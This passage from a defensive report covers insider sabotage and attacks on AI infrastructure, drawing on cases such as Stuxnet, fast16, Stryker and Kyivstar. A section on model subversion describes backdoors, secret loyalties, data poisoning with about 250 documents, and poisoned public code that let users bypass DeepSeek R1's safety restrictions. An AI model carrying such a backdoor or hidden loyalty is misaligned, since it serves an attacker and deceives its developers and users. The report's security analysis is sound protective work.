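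*AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), a report in the Hong Kong newspaper 星島頭條, says the deletion ran for 17 hours before anyone stopped it. The company lost 89 terabytes of data, including training material and models it had developed for games. A court sentenced the engineer to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay 204,000 yuan in compensation. His appeal failed.

The engineer said he had thought the files were useless. Prosecutors concluded that he had wanted to make room for an acquaintance's model, which he had agreed to run on the company's machines. Whichever explanation is true, closing his account on the day of the move would have prevented the deletion, and so would permissions that confined him to his own department's files. Dual authorisation would have required a second person to approve such a large deletion. If the deletion ran at an even rate of about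 5 terabytes an hour, an alarm within the first hour would have saved nearly all the data.

Many organisations remove access when someone leaves but forget to do so when someone changes teams. Disabling someone's main account may also not be enough, because they may know shared passwords, hold digital keys that work without the account, or have left programs running. If the organisation keeps an up-to-date list of everything each person can access, an administrator can revoke all of that access within minutes.

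### Warning signs

The best-known research on insider sabotage comes from CERT, a computer-security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2005, CERT and the US Secret Service published a study of 49 cases that occurred in American organisations between 1996 and 2002. In about nine cases out of ten, something at work triggered the attack, most often a dismissal or a dispute with the employer. About four in five saboteurs had already worried people at work, for example by arguing with colleagues or failing to turn up. Most had received administrator or similar rights when they were hired, but fewer than half still had authorised access when they attacked.

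The last finding strongly supports removing access promptly. The behavioural findings are harder to use. The researchers studied only known saboteurs, so they could not say how many equally angry employees did no harm. Disputes at work are too common to identify the few people who would attack, as are angry posts about data centres. Witnesses who know how a case ended may remember earlier behaviour as more sinister than it seemed at the time. The cases are also old and come from workplaces quite unlike an AI laboratory where hundreds of people share a cluster.

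Of the two Chinese cases, ByteDance's fits the pattern better. The company's notice describes a grievance, and Tian says that members of his team had complained to their manager without result. In the Beijing case, prosecutors described a secret favour for an acquaintance, not anger at the employer. A manager who watched only for disgruntled staff could easily have missed that engineer.

Warning signs are therefore most useful when they prompt a response that would be reasonable even if the employee is innocent. After a dispute over computing time, a manager can settle it and check whether anyone has more access than their work requires. Unusual actions on the system, such as a login to a colleague's machine or a change to a shared library outside the normal process, justify a closer look because they are more directly connected to sabotage than a dispute is. Vetting before hiring, which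 the draft Security Level 5 standard divides into tiers, cannot detect a grievance that begins years later.

### A hidden recorder at OpenAI

OpenAI's response to alleged spying in 2026 is a useful comparison. On 30 September, employees found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company contacted the FBI, which arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on 9 October. He is charged with trying to intercept conversations, which carries a maximum sentence of five years, according to a Justice Department statement summarised in Qazinform's *OpenAI engineer charged over hidden recorder*. The government has not accused him of sabotage.

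The room had no camera when someone planted the recorder. According to the complaint described in Mint's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, cameras elsewhere had filmed Alfozan near the room about six times in September, although he had no authority to enter it. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, which filmed him coming in and looking behind the television on 5 October. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* reports that on the same day security staff opened a bag he had left unattended and found a similar recorder. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

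ByteDance's team reportedly spoke to its suspect much earlier. By the former colleagues' account, the team found altered code on 30 July 2024, and its leader asked Tian that day why he had logged in to the machine. Tian said he wanted to study the code, and the team put the matter aside for lack of further evidence. The next day a colleague found suspicious programs in Tian's personal folder. A saboteur warned by the leader's question could have deleted them overnight. The leader should have had the logs and the folder copied before questioning Tian.

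Waiting is safer in a spying case than in a sabotage case. Once a company has found a recorder, it can move sensitive meetings elsewhere while it collects evidence. But someone who can delete backups or alter weights might do irreversible damage in minutes. An operator that suspects sabotage can reduce the person's access in stages. It can first quietly remove their power to delete data or change shared software, then preserve the evidence, and close their remaining accounts and cancel their building pass when someone confronts them. If an attack is already under way, the operator has to cut off all access at once. Tian says that after he was discovered, he quickly lost access to the whole system, including the company's chat program.

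### False suspicion, privacy and trust

A login record identifies an account, but another person may have used it. Tian's explanation for his login was also plausible, since researchers often read each other's code. His team leader was right not to treat the login alone as proof. Weak evidence can justify suspending someone's permission to delete files, because the operator can restore it the next day. A dismissal or public accusation should require much stronger evidence, because it may harm an innocent person for years.

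Colleagues can suffer from false suspicion too. 凤凰网's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026) quotes ByteDance insiders who say Tian blamed another intern for the attacks. Tian denies this. Logs that neither of them could alter would have protected whichever intern was innocent.

The OpenAI case also includes evidence that looks suspicious but may be harmless. According to Metz and Mekelburg's *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*, prosecutors pointed to several electronic devices in Alfozan's home, and his lawyers replied that these monitored heat, water use and the cat's litter box. In October the judge kept him in jail because he might flee to Saudi Arabia, but on 24 November the same judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays a CNBC report,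 quotes a defence motion in which his lawyers said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors replied that the investigation was not over.

The complaint also cites questions about recording devices asked from a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife. Such records may be relevant after someone finds a hidden recorder, but searching relatives' chatbot questions as a routine precaution would expose the private lives of many innocent people. This is a particular temptation for an AI company, because its employees' families may use its products. The company should require a legal order before its security staff can read relatives' conversations.

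Most of the evidence needed to investigate sabotage is on the cluster. Without reading private messages, an operator can record who changes shared code, stops jobs or deletes data. It should tell staff what it records and apply the same rules to executives, who often have the widest access. Employees who expect fair treatment are more likely to report a colleague's odd behaviour or admit their own mistakes. The former colleagues say they had opened their investigation to everyone involved because they trusted one another. Restricting who can change shared software would have let them keep much of that openness.

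## Stuxnet and sabotage meant to pass for ordinary faults

Tian's colleagues at ByteDance say they spent months looking for a technical fault before they suspected a person. Engineers at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, had the same difficulty on a larger scale when malware called Stuxnet damaged centrifuges while the control-room screens showed normal readings. It went undetected for three years. Kim Zetter's 2026 Zero Day article *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* attributes Stuxnet to the United States and Israel. Hardware in AI training clusters fails often, so sabotage there could also be mistaken for ordinary faults.

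### How the damage stayed hidden

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it at high speed in a thin rotor, which can break if the gas pressure or the speed is wrong. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), an analysis of the malware and the plant, identifies two attacks. The earlier one raised the pressure, and the later one, which was much simpler, changed the rotors' speed. Both worked through industrial controllers, the small computers that read a plant's sensors and operate its valves and motors.

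The earlier version cut the plant's control program off from the real sensors and valves. It also took over the monitoring system, so the operators saw no sign of the attack, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). The malware closed valves in six of the 18 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, in one part of the plant. The institute does not know why the attack left out the other 12, but suggests that damage to only six might not have made the operators suspicious.

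The centrifuges' poor quality helped hide the sabotage. Langner writes that Iran used an old design it never managed to run reliably, but could build the machines faster than they broke. When one began to vibrate, a protection system closed the valves around it and the others kept running. The isolated machine appeared on the control-room screen as a grey dot among green ones. Grey dots are visible in official press photographs from 2008, so the staff evidently considered them normal. The earlier attack worked through this protection system.

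AI clusters cope with faults in a similar way. Software can automatically restart an interrupted run from its last checkpoint and move the work off the failed machine. This saves a lot of time, but if nobody reviews the restarts, a saboteur's interruptions go unnoticed among them.

### What happened to 1,000 centrifuges

The Christian Science Monitor reports that international inspectors counted 8,692 installed centrifuges at Natanz in November 2009. By February 2010 Iran had taken about 1,000 of them, or 11.5 per cent, out of use. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) found that this was more than the expected breakage, even for such unreliable machines, and wrote that Stuxnet could have caused it.

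The loss of the centrifuges is well established, but the cause is less certain. Langner points out that nobody has published how many controllers the malware infected, and that the problems of 2009 could in theory have had a completely different cause. The timing and the malware's design make Stuxnet the most likely explanation for much of the loss. Ordinary wear was also breaking centrifuges, so the number of broken machines does not show how many Stuxnet destroyed.

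Estimates of Stuxnet's effect on Iran's nuclear programme are modest. In February 2011 Albright and colleagues called the effect significant, according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011), but Iran had kept adding to its stock of enriched uranium. Iran Times quotes their conclusion that destroying centrifuges by cyberattack may be harder than people commonly think. They also estimated that Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges in all. Iran had deployed 9,000, broken 1,000 in routine operation and lost another 1,000 to Stuxnet, which would leave materials for 1,000 to 4,000 more. The attack may therefore have limited Iran's ability to expand more than it reduced output at the time.

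### Measuring by a separate channel

After Stuxnet became public, many plant owners turned to antivirus software, security updates and air gaps, which keep a network off the internet. Langner thinks they had misunderstood the attack. In 2007 someone had submitted a sample of the first version to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files, and no antivirus company understood what it was. Keeping malware out is still worthwhile, but an operator also needs a way to detect malware that gets in.

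The Natanz operators judged their centrifuges by readings that passed through computers the attacker controlled. A pressure gauge with its own dial would have given them a separate reading to compare with the screens. Such a gauge helps only if someone compares the two regularly and investigates any disagreement. Staff who trust the main screen may assume that the gauge is broken.

An AI operator can check its own systems in the same way. If the cluster's software reports that every accelerator is busy while the building's electricity meter shows that power use has fallen by a fifth, one of the two is wrong. The hypothetical ambulance operator could keep its fixed set of past calls on a computer that the shared control plane cannot reach, and score every new version of the model there. An intruder who lowered the model's accuracy and falsified the scores on the cluster would still have to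 break into the second computer to hide the change.

### Fast16 and the wrong answers

In April 2026 SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, described fast16, malware from 2005 that corrupted calculations instead of machines. The researchers said it spread in order to produce "equivalent inaccurate calculations across an entire facility" (The Hacker News, 2026).

In May, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed the main finding, that the fast16 malware altered results in two commercial programs that engineers use to simulate crashes and explosions. It did so only in simulations of a nuclear detonation, where it lowered the reported pressures. This could make a successful simulation look like a failure, the reverse of Stuxnet, which made failing equipment look healthy.

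Other early claims need correcting. SentinelOne said fast16 came at least five years before Stuxnet, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Identify Fast16 Sabotage Malware That Pre-Dates Stuxnet*, but Zero Day reports that Stuxnet was already in development in 2005 and reached Iranian machines in 2007. SentinelOne also thought the errors might contribute to catastrophic physical damage. The physicist David Albright, who had studied the losses at Natanz, doubts that any faulty result led to such damage and expects that the engineers mostly lost time and confidence.

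Iran is the likely target, though nobody has proved it. Zero Day says nuclear experts are certain of this, but Albright, whom it quotes, could not rule out North Korea or Syria. His institute's analysis, in Homeland Security News Wire's *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs*, calls Iran only a "credible target".

How the engineers reacted is also unknown. Fast16 could tamper with up to ten versions of the simulation software, and its developers seem to have added support for an older version after a newer one. Symantec suggests this was because the engineers blamed the software for the odd results and went back to an earlier release. Checking the results on another computer on the same network would not have helped either, because fast16 spread to those machines and made them give the same wrong answer.

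Checking whether related numbers agree may work better. According to Symantec, fast16 changed single outputs, which could leave them inconsistent with other values that depend on them, and an expert might have noticed the mismatch. In AI training, the error on test text, the scores on practical tasks and the power consumed normally change in related ways, so an attacker who falsifies one has to falsify the others to match.

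Symantec also advises operators to list the drivers on their computers regularly and investigate any they don't recognise. Drivers are low-level programs that connect an operating system to hardware and files, and fast16 used one to alter other software. Researchers rarely need to install new drivers, so this check is practical even on a research cluster, where it would be impractical to keep an approved list of all programs.

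### Sabotage and subversion of a model

A saboteur could use fast16's approach against an AI developer by leaving a good model alone and lowering its test scores, so that the developer abandons a method that works. Most research on AI integrity is about attacks on the model itself. The sabotage that Banerjee and Aarne describe can reduce a model's abilities, make it unreliable, or make it use more computation than it should.

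Banerjee and Aarne describe three forms of subversion, which makes the model serve the attacker. The forms differ mainly in how hard they are to find. A systematic bias, such as sympathy for one government, affects many answers, so testers can find it by asking enough political questions. Testers may miss a backdoor because they never use its trigger. A model with a secret loyalty would pursue the attacker's interests in many situations without a trigger and conceal that it was doing so. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models were not yet capable of this at the time of writing, but might be soon.

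The table sets out the main routes to both kinds of attack.

| Route | Access the attacker needs | Useful check | What can escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned public data | None inside the company | Filters and records of where data came from | Text written to resemble ordinary pages |
| Poisoned examples in later, private training | An insider or a stolen account | Records of who added each example | Examples designed to pass the filters |
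| Altered weights | Permission to change model files | Checksums; a jump in the model's error | Changes made before the first checksum |
| Swapped model | Permission to replace model files | Signatures checked when the model loads | A replacement signed with a stolen key |
| Altered training software | Access to the code or the cluster | A repeat run with clean software | Damage too small to stand out |

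Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned data the main threat. They find the attacks in the last row plausible but do not study them. Those attacks deserve more attention, since the former colleagues allege that training software was altered at ByteDance.

Filters have trouble catching poisoned examples in later training. In one experiment that Banerjee and Aarne describe, researchers told an AI reviewer exactly how the attack worked and what the backdoor did, but the reviewer still failed to filter out the poisoned examples. In another, a model learned a backdoor by generalising from training data that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Controlling who can add examples is therefore at least as important as inspecting them.

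### What checkpoints and checksums can prove

During training, developers regularly test a model on text kept out of the training data. With each checkpoint, they log the model's loss on that text, a number that rises as its predictions get worse. Plotted over time, these numbers form a loss curve, which normally falls quickly at first and then slowly.

Random noise causes a jump that is easy to see on this curve. If the logged loss is 2.10 at one checkpoint and 2.08 at the next, adding noise to the second file might raise its loss to 2.40. Setting many weights to zero is also easy to spot, because an engineer can count the zeros.

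Small changes are harder to see on the loss curve, since the loss may vary by 0.01 between checkpoints for innocent reasons. But when engineers retest the same checkpoint file on the same text, they should get almost exactly the loss recorded in the log, so even a difference of 0.005 would be suspicious. The log has to be stored where the attacker cannot edit it.

This comparison cannot reveal damage that was already there when the developer logged the checkpoint. It can also miss a backdoor. If a trigger appears in one of every 100,000 test passages and raises the loss on that passage from 2 to 10, the average loss rises by only 0.00008.

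A checksum, a short value computed from every byte of a file, reveals a change to even a single weight. An attacker who can replace the file may be able to replace a checksum stored beside it, so the developer should sign the checksum with a key kept elsewhere. Banerjee and Aarne consider signed checkpoints the most promising defence against a swapped model, provided someone checks them at each stage of development.

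A valid signature proves that the file is identical to one that somebody signed with that key, but not that the training data were clean or that the key's rightful owner signed it. An attacker could also put back an old version with a known flaw, whose signature is still valid, so the serving system needs a record of which version it should be running. If the system checks the file only as it loads, an intruder could change the weights in memory afterwards.

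Operators often compress a model by storing its weights with less precision, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The compressed file needs a new checksum and signature. Operators should also test it as well as the original, since Smith and Ingram cite research in which an attacker prepared a model so that compression triggered harmful behaviour. For models from outside, Smith and Ingram recommend checking signatures, scanning for malicious code and trying the model on an isolated machine first.

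### The 250-document finding

Outsiders can poison public data without breaking into anything. In 2025, Anthropic researchers used about 250 malicious documents to plant backdoors in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, according to Banerjee and Aarne. The number of documents needed stayed about the same for larger models, even though they usually train on more text.

So few documents are hard to find by reading samples. In a training set of a billion documents, 250 are one in four million. A team that read 10,000 documents at random would have about one chance in 400 of seeing even one of the 250.

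The experiment does not show that 250 documents can take over any model. Leading models have far more than 13 billion parameters, so applying the result to them is an extrapolation. However, Banerjee and Aarne also cite a study of 24 leading models in which larger ones learned harmful behaviour faster from poisoned data. The backdoor in the main experiment only made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is much simpler than writing code with subtle security flaws. The researchers also put the documents into the training data themselves. A real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters and could not be sure the developer would use them.

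Data poisoning has worked outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1, and that this let users bypass the model's safety restrictions. He worked alone, without access to DeepSeek's systems.

### Why most alarms are false

Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 accelerators, or nearly eight a day. At the same rate per accelerator, a cluster of 100,000 would have about 47 a day. Engineers cannot investigate every one as possible sabotage, so they might use a program to pick out the suspicious ones.

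Suppose that one interruption in 10,000 is sabotage, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of sabotage but also flags 1 per cent of ordinary faults. Among a million interruptions, 100 are sabotage and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary faults. Only 90 of its 10,089 alarms, or 0.9 per cent, are for sabotage.

This is the base-rate problem: as with the angry posts about data centres, innocent cases so outnumber the guilty ones that even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. If *s* is the share of interruptions that are sabotage, *d* the share of sabotage that the detector catches and *f* the share of faults that it wrongly flags, the chance that an alarm is real is

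*sd* / (*sd* + (1 − *s*)*f*).

The next table shows how much different improvements would help.

| Detector | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.9 per cent |
| Catches all sabotage | 1 per cent |
| Wrongly flags only one fault in 1,000 | 8 per cent |
| Wrongly flags only one fault in 10,000 | 47 per cent |
| As above, with a second, independent test of equal quality | 45 per cent |

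Reducing false alarms changes the result a great deal, while catching the last tenth of the sabotage barely affects it. The second test in the last row has a drawback, since the two tests together catch only 81 per cent of sabotage. Most of the gain would also disappear if both tests relied on the same falsified log.

A detector can still be worth having even if almost all its alarms are false. A cluster that failed as often as Meta's would take about three and a half years to reach 10,000 interruptions. In that time the detector would raise about 100 alarms, or one every 13 days, and an engineer could easily spend a few hours investigating each. But the operator cannot treat a single alarm as evidence against an employee.

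The one-in-10,000 figure is invented, and nobody knows the true one. Someone who wants to delay a project will probably interrupt it more than once, so several alarms on one project in a week are stronger evidence of sabotage than the same number spread across the cluster over a year. Sabotage that slows a model's learning without stopping the run would not appear among the interruptions, so the operator still needs to test checkpoints even when nothing seems wrong.

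### Investigating an alarm

Engineers can narrow down the cause by rerunning the affected part of training from the same checkpoint, changing one more thing each time. Because training is not deterministic, they also need to rerun a healthy period a few times to learn how much variation is normal.

| What the engineers replace | Likely cause if the problem disappears |
|---|---|
| The machines | A faulty chip, or tampering on the original machines |
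| The machines and the software | A bug or a malicious change in the software |
| The machines, the software and the data for that period | Corrupt or poisoned examples |
| All of these and the starting checkpoint | Damage from earlier in the run |

Fast16 shows why the replacements must be fully separate. If engineers copy the old software onto new machines, they may copy the tampering too. A careful team would rebuild the software from reviewed code, on machines that the usual administrator accounts cannot access.

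If the damage is older, the team has to find the first bad checkpoint. The ambulance operator saves a checkpoint every six hours and keeps each one for a year, so it has 1,460. The team can find the first bad one in at most 11 tests by testing the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. This works only if the damage persists once it appears and the test is sensitive enough to detect it. The team should also compare each file's checksum with the signed record, because a mismatch means the file changed after the developer saved it.

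None of these tests reveals intent, since a careless update and a malicious one can have the same effect. The team next looks at what changed shortly before the trouble began, including code, data, drivers and permissions. It should also check which projects were affected. A failing chip affects whatever job is running on it, so faults that follow one project's jobs from machine to machine need another explanation. The cause may be innocent, such as a software library that only that project uses.

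An employee may have been logged in during every unexplained failure by coincidence. If 200 employees are each logged in half the time, about six of them will have been logged in for all of the first five failures by chance. After ten failures, the expected number falls to 0.2, so an employee who was logged in for all ten deserves a closer look. Even then, a night-shift engineer may be present at every failure because the failures happen at night.

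The operator can resume training before it has an answer by restarting from the last checkpoint that passed the tests, on different machines and with freshly built software. If it has not ruled out poisoned data, it should also leave out the suspect examples, or the model may learn the same backdoor again.

Most investigations will probably trace the fault to a broken chip or a bug, and the team should record how it reached that conclusion. Zero Day reports that Stuxnet kept harming Iran's programme after its discovery because the engineers no longer trusted their computers and equipment. An operator who has a record of the tests a machine passed can put it back to work and explain to staff why it is safe to use.

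## Attacks that turn administrators' own tools against the system

Stuxnet and fast16 were malicious programs, which a defender could in principle find and remove. An intruder with a stolen administrator account may not need a malicious program, because the administrators' own software already has commands for erasing machines and files. On 11 March 2026, ten days after Iranian drones first hit Amazon's Gulf data centres, attackers used such a command against Stryker, an American medical-equipment maker with 56,000 employees. In December 2023, other attackers wiped thousands of servers and computers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator. AI operators run their machines with tools similar to those used at both companies.

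### What the attackers erased at Stryker

Stryker managed its staff's computers and phones through Microsoft Intune, a service that lets administrators use one web page to install software, enforce security rules and erase lost phones. On the day of the attack, Krebs on Security (2026) cited an anonymous source who said the attackers had apparently used Intune to send an erase command to every connected device. According to another unnamed source cited in TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices*, the attackers took over an Intune administrator's account and used it to create a Global Administrator, an account with power over all of a company's Microsoft systems. The source said they then erased almost 80,000 devices within hours.

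Handala, the group that claimed the attack, put the total at more than 200,000, and Stryker gave no number in its updates to customers. The lower figure is more believable, since the attackers had reason to exaggerate. Investigators found no evidence for Handala's claim that it had stolen 50 terabytes of data. The Justice Department (2026) says Iran's intelligence ministry ran Handala's websites, and announced on 19 March that it had seized four of the ministry's web addresses. The group had a site running again within a day, according to CP24's *Iran linked hackers restore website after US seizes domains* (2026).

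Stryker (2026) told US regulators that it identified the incident on 11 March, but employees may have noticed its effects first. Tom's Hardware's *Iran hacking group claims attack on med-tech company Stryker* collects unverified posts in which employees said their devices went blank at about 3:30 a.m. on the US east coast. It was then 7:30 a.m. in Ireland, where Stryker sent more than 5,000 workers home. Some employees had connected their own phones to the company's systems and lost the data on them, including the codes they needed to log in to their accounts.

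The attackers used malware, although early reports and Stryker itself at first said they had not. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) corrected this on 23 March, after investigators had found a malicious file that ran commands and hid the intruders' activity but could not spread to other machines. A scanner that recognised the file might have exposed the intruders before the erasure, but it would probably not have blocked the erase command, which came from Stryker's own management service.

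Stryker's chief executive, Kevin Lobo, told investors that the company "couldn't make product for almost 3 weeks", according to the *Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Some production lines restarted earlier, and all its plants were working again in the week of 1 April. Hospitals had to reschedule some operations that needed custom-made implants. Healthcare Dive reports that quarterly sales grew by only 2.6 per cent, to $6 billion, after growing by at least 10 per cent in every quarter of 2025. Growth of 10 per cent would have brought in about $430 million more. Stryker expected to recover most of the lost sales later in the year.

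### Months inside Kyivstar

The attack on Kyivstar began at about 5 a.m. on 12 December 2023 and cut off some 24 million users for days. Cash machines that relied on its network stopped working, and air-raid sirens failed to work properly in some regions. Illia Vitiuk, then head of cybersecurity at Ukraine's security service, told Reuters that the intruders had been inside the company's systems since at least May and had probably had full access since November (Insurance Journal, 2024). He was "pretty sure" they belonged to Sandworm, a Russian military hacking unit.

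Vitiuk said the attack "completely destroyed the core of a telecoms operator". But Kyivstar's chief executive, Oleksandr Komarov, said it destroyed some core functions, according to The Record. The company restored all its services by 20 December, which suggests it still had usable copies of much of what it needed.

The intruders spent more than six months inside before they destroyed anything. The security service thought their access would have let them locate phones and read text messages, but the intruders gave up that access when they wiped the servers. A defender who finds a spy in the control plane therefore cannot assume that the spy will only steal. The wiping also destroyed evidence, and more than two weeks later investigators still did not know how the intruders had got in.

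Recovery is also harder when an intruder has had access for a long time, because every backup the operator still has may date from after the break-in and contain accounts or programs that the intruder added. Restoring the whole system would then let the intruder back in. The operator can reduce this risk by building a new control plane from trusted software and restoring only data, such as model weights, after testing it.

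### How a legitimate command destroys data

Control-plane software such as Intune checks whether an account has permission to issue a command, then passes the command to the machines, which are configured to accept it. Malware scanners look for harmful files and programs that behave suspiciously. An erase command sent through the normal management program is neither, which is why it raised no alarm at Stryker, according to a source cited in DCOD's *Microsoft Intune détourné pour effacer 200 000 terminaux Stryker* (2026).

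A stolen administrator account also saves the attacker work. Malware has to spread from machine to machine and may run on only one operating system, whereas Intune already reached Stryker's computers and phones. The account may let the attacker create more administrators, change backup settings and switch off logs. Removing a malicious program from one machine doesn't take away any of those powers.

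Nobody has established publicly how the attackers got the Stryker account. RANE's *FBI seizes infrastructure of Iran linked group behind Stryker hack* (2026) judges that malware that steals passwords was the likely method. At Kyivstar, investigators recovered malware that stole password hashes, the scrambled forms in which computers store passwords.

An insider can attack with an account they already have. *Messer North America engineer sentenced for New Jersey network sabotage* (Topping, 2026) describes an engineer who locked his fellow administrators out of an industrial company's network in 2023 and demanded $750,000. A court sentenced him to 32 months in prison. Stryker also had to regain access to its own systems. An operator can prepare for losing access by setting up an emergency administrator account that does not depend on the normal login system. Its login key belongs in a safe,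 and any use of it should alert several people.

### Which step each defence interrupts

A week after the Stryker attack, CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, recommended three measures for device-management systems: roles with the fewest possible permissions, phishing-resistant logins, and a second administrator's approval for actions such as erasing devices. Microsoft and Stryker contributed to the advice, but it does not identify which of these measures Stryker lacked. The table lists other common defences.

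| Defence | Step it interrupts | How an attacker might get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Login keys that resist phishing | Logging in with a stolen password | Take over a session after the administrator logs in |
| Separate administrator computers | Infecting the machine an administrator uses | Attack through a supplier's management software |
| Access for an hour at a time | Using an account whenever convenient | Wait for the hour, or request access in the owner's name |
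| Dual authorisation | Ordering a mass deletion | Control a second account, or rely on a careless approver |
| Deletion limits | Erasing everything before anyone reacts | Delete slowly, or raise the limit first |
| Delayed deletion | Making a deletion final | Stay unnoticed until the delay ends |
| Immutable and offline backups | Destroying the last copy | Corrupt the data before the backup runs |

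A phishing-resistant key is a small device, or a protected chip in a computer, that proves the user's identity only to the genuine website. If an administrator opens a convincing copy of the login page, the key sends that page nothing the attacker can reuse. The key cannot protect a session already open on an infected computer, so administrators should use a separate computer for powerful commands and never read email or browse the web on it.

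Programs also have accounts, and they log in without a person present to touch a security key. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes a state-backed group that used an AI agent to speed up an attack through ConnectWise, a supplier of remote-management software. The attack let the group misuse the credentials of applications in customers' Microsoft 365 systems. An operator can limit this danger by giving each program few permissions, replacing its credentials often and accepting them only from the machines where it normally runs.

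With hour-long access, an administrator has ordinary permissions most of the time and requests more for an hour when a task needs them. Someone who needs full powers for five hours a week would hold them for 3 per cent of the week. This defends well against an intruder in a hurry, but less well against a patient one like the one at Kyivstar. It helps more if a colleague has to approve each request.

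Dual authorisation fails if one intruder can act as both people. The attackers at Stryker reportedly created a new top-level account, and if only the erase command had required a second approval, they might have used that account to give it. CISA advises also requiring approval for changes to administrators' roles, which avoids this problem. The operator should apply the same rule to changes in the approval system. The approver's screen should state the consequence plainly, such as "erase 79,640 devices", because people who approve dozens of vague requests a day soon stop reading them.

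An hourly limit on erasing devices is useful even if both approvers fail. If the service allows 50 erasures an hour and staff take three hours to stop an attack, the company loses 150 devices. At that rate, erasing 80,000 would take 67 days. The limit has to cover the whole organisation, since an attacker with ten accounts could otherwise erase ten times as many. A company that loses a few phones a week would rarely notice the limit.

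Delayed deletion hides a file at once but keeps it recoverable for a set period, such as 30 days. It suits stored data better than stolen phones, which an owner wants to erase immediately. The command that permanently erases deleted files early needs the same protection as any other mass deletion, or an attacker will delete the files and then use it to erase them for good.

Nobody, not even an administrator, can alter or delete an immutable backup for a set period. Its protection depends on the system that enforces the period, so the backup should be kept under another company's account or on machines that the main administrators cannot reach. Network commands cannot reach an offline backup, such as a disk in a safe, but it goes out of date quickly because someone has to connect it to update it.

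### Events that should raise an alarm

Alarms are most useful for steps that an intruder needs and administrators seldom take. An alarm on every deletion would be useless, because an ordinary company deletes files all day. But if a company creates only four top-level administrator accounts a year, somebody can phone a colleague to confirm each one. The same applies when an administrator shortens how long backups are kept, weakens an approval rule, adds a credential to a powerful program or turns off logging. An alarm should also go off when a machine suddenly stops sending logs.

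In an intrusion that the security company CyberProof investigated in 2026, the victim company missed several chances to catch the intruder. According to ThreatRoundup's *Stealer Log, No MFA, Domain Admin* (2026), the intruder logged in with a stolen password, looked up accounts about 41,000 times and re-enabled a disabled account that controlled the victim's Windows network. The victim noticed only when the intruder scanned a decoy backup server. Decoys produce few false alarms because employees have no reason to touch them, but a careful intruder may never find one. An alarm on the re-enabled account would not have depended on the intruder finding a decoy.

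The alarm for deletions should depend on how many are attempted. If a team normally deletes up to 40 checkpoints a day, an attempt to delete 400 in ten minutes should alert someone and pause all deletions until that person confirms them. A false alarm does little harm because it only delays some tidying up. The pause matters because both attacks began early in the morning, when the people who could have stopped them may have been asleep.

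Staff need to receive the alarm through a channel that the attacker cannot disable. Stryker's Irish staff reportedly used WhatsApp for updates because anything connected to the company's network had stopped working. An operator should be able to call its on-duty engineer on a phone that the company's management system does not control.

### Commands that could destroy an AI service

An AI operator's control plane can erase far more valuable things than office laptops. Some of the dangerous commands do not look like deletions.

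| Command | Normal purpose | What it could do in an attack | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a storage area | Clear out finished experiments | Remove weights and checkpoints | Two approvers and a 30-day delay |
| Shorten how long storage keeps files | Save money | Make the storage system delete old checkpoints automatically | The same rules as for a deletion |
| Delete an encryption key | Retire old data permanently | Make every file that needs the key unreadable, including backups | A 30-day delay and an offline copy of the key |
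| Delete or reinstall a serving cluster | Replace old machines | Stop the service until engineers rebuild the cluster | Changes at only one site at a time |
| Remove servers' permission to read the weights | Correct an access mistake | Stop servers from reloading the model after a restart | An alarm and a quick way to undo the change |
| Close a cloud account | End a contract | Cut off or delete everything in the account | A copy with another provider |

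The hypothetical ambulance operator runs its East and West sites through one control plane, so one command could stop both. The operator could set the control plane to wait an hour before making the same change at the second site. If an attacker deleted the serving cluster at East, staff would have that hour to freeze further changes, and West could still meet three quarters of peak demand.

A serving machine loads a copy of the model's weights into its own memory, so it can often keep answering requests after someone has deleted the stored files. Restarting the machine would erase that copy. Engineers should therefore check that they can still read the stored weights before restarting anything, and if they can't, try to save a copy from a running machine.

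The operator's 12-month backup at West already has its own accounts. It would be safer still if it fetched new checkpoints from East, instead of East sending them. East's administrators would then need no permission to write to the backup, and an intruder who controlled East would have no account on the backup to misuse. The backup should also have different administrators from the main system and a separate way to log in.

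The attack on Stryker provides some evidence that such separation works. The company's hospital communication services on Amazon's and Google's clouds kept running while its internal Microsoft systems were down, which the company attributed to the services' separate design. One of them used a Microsoft login service that the attack did not reach. That may have been partly luck, because a shared login system could have given the attackers a way in.

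The operator could keep a further copy of the weights now in service offline in another building. A copy updated monthly would not meet the eight-hour recovery point for training, but it could restore the ambulance service if every online copy were lost. Staff should practise restoring it on empty machines at least once a year. They may discover that they also need a particular software version or a password stored only on the original system.

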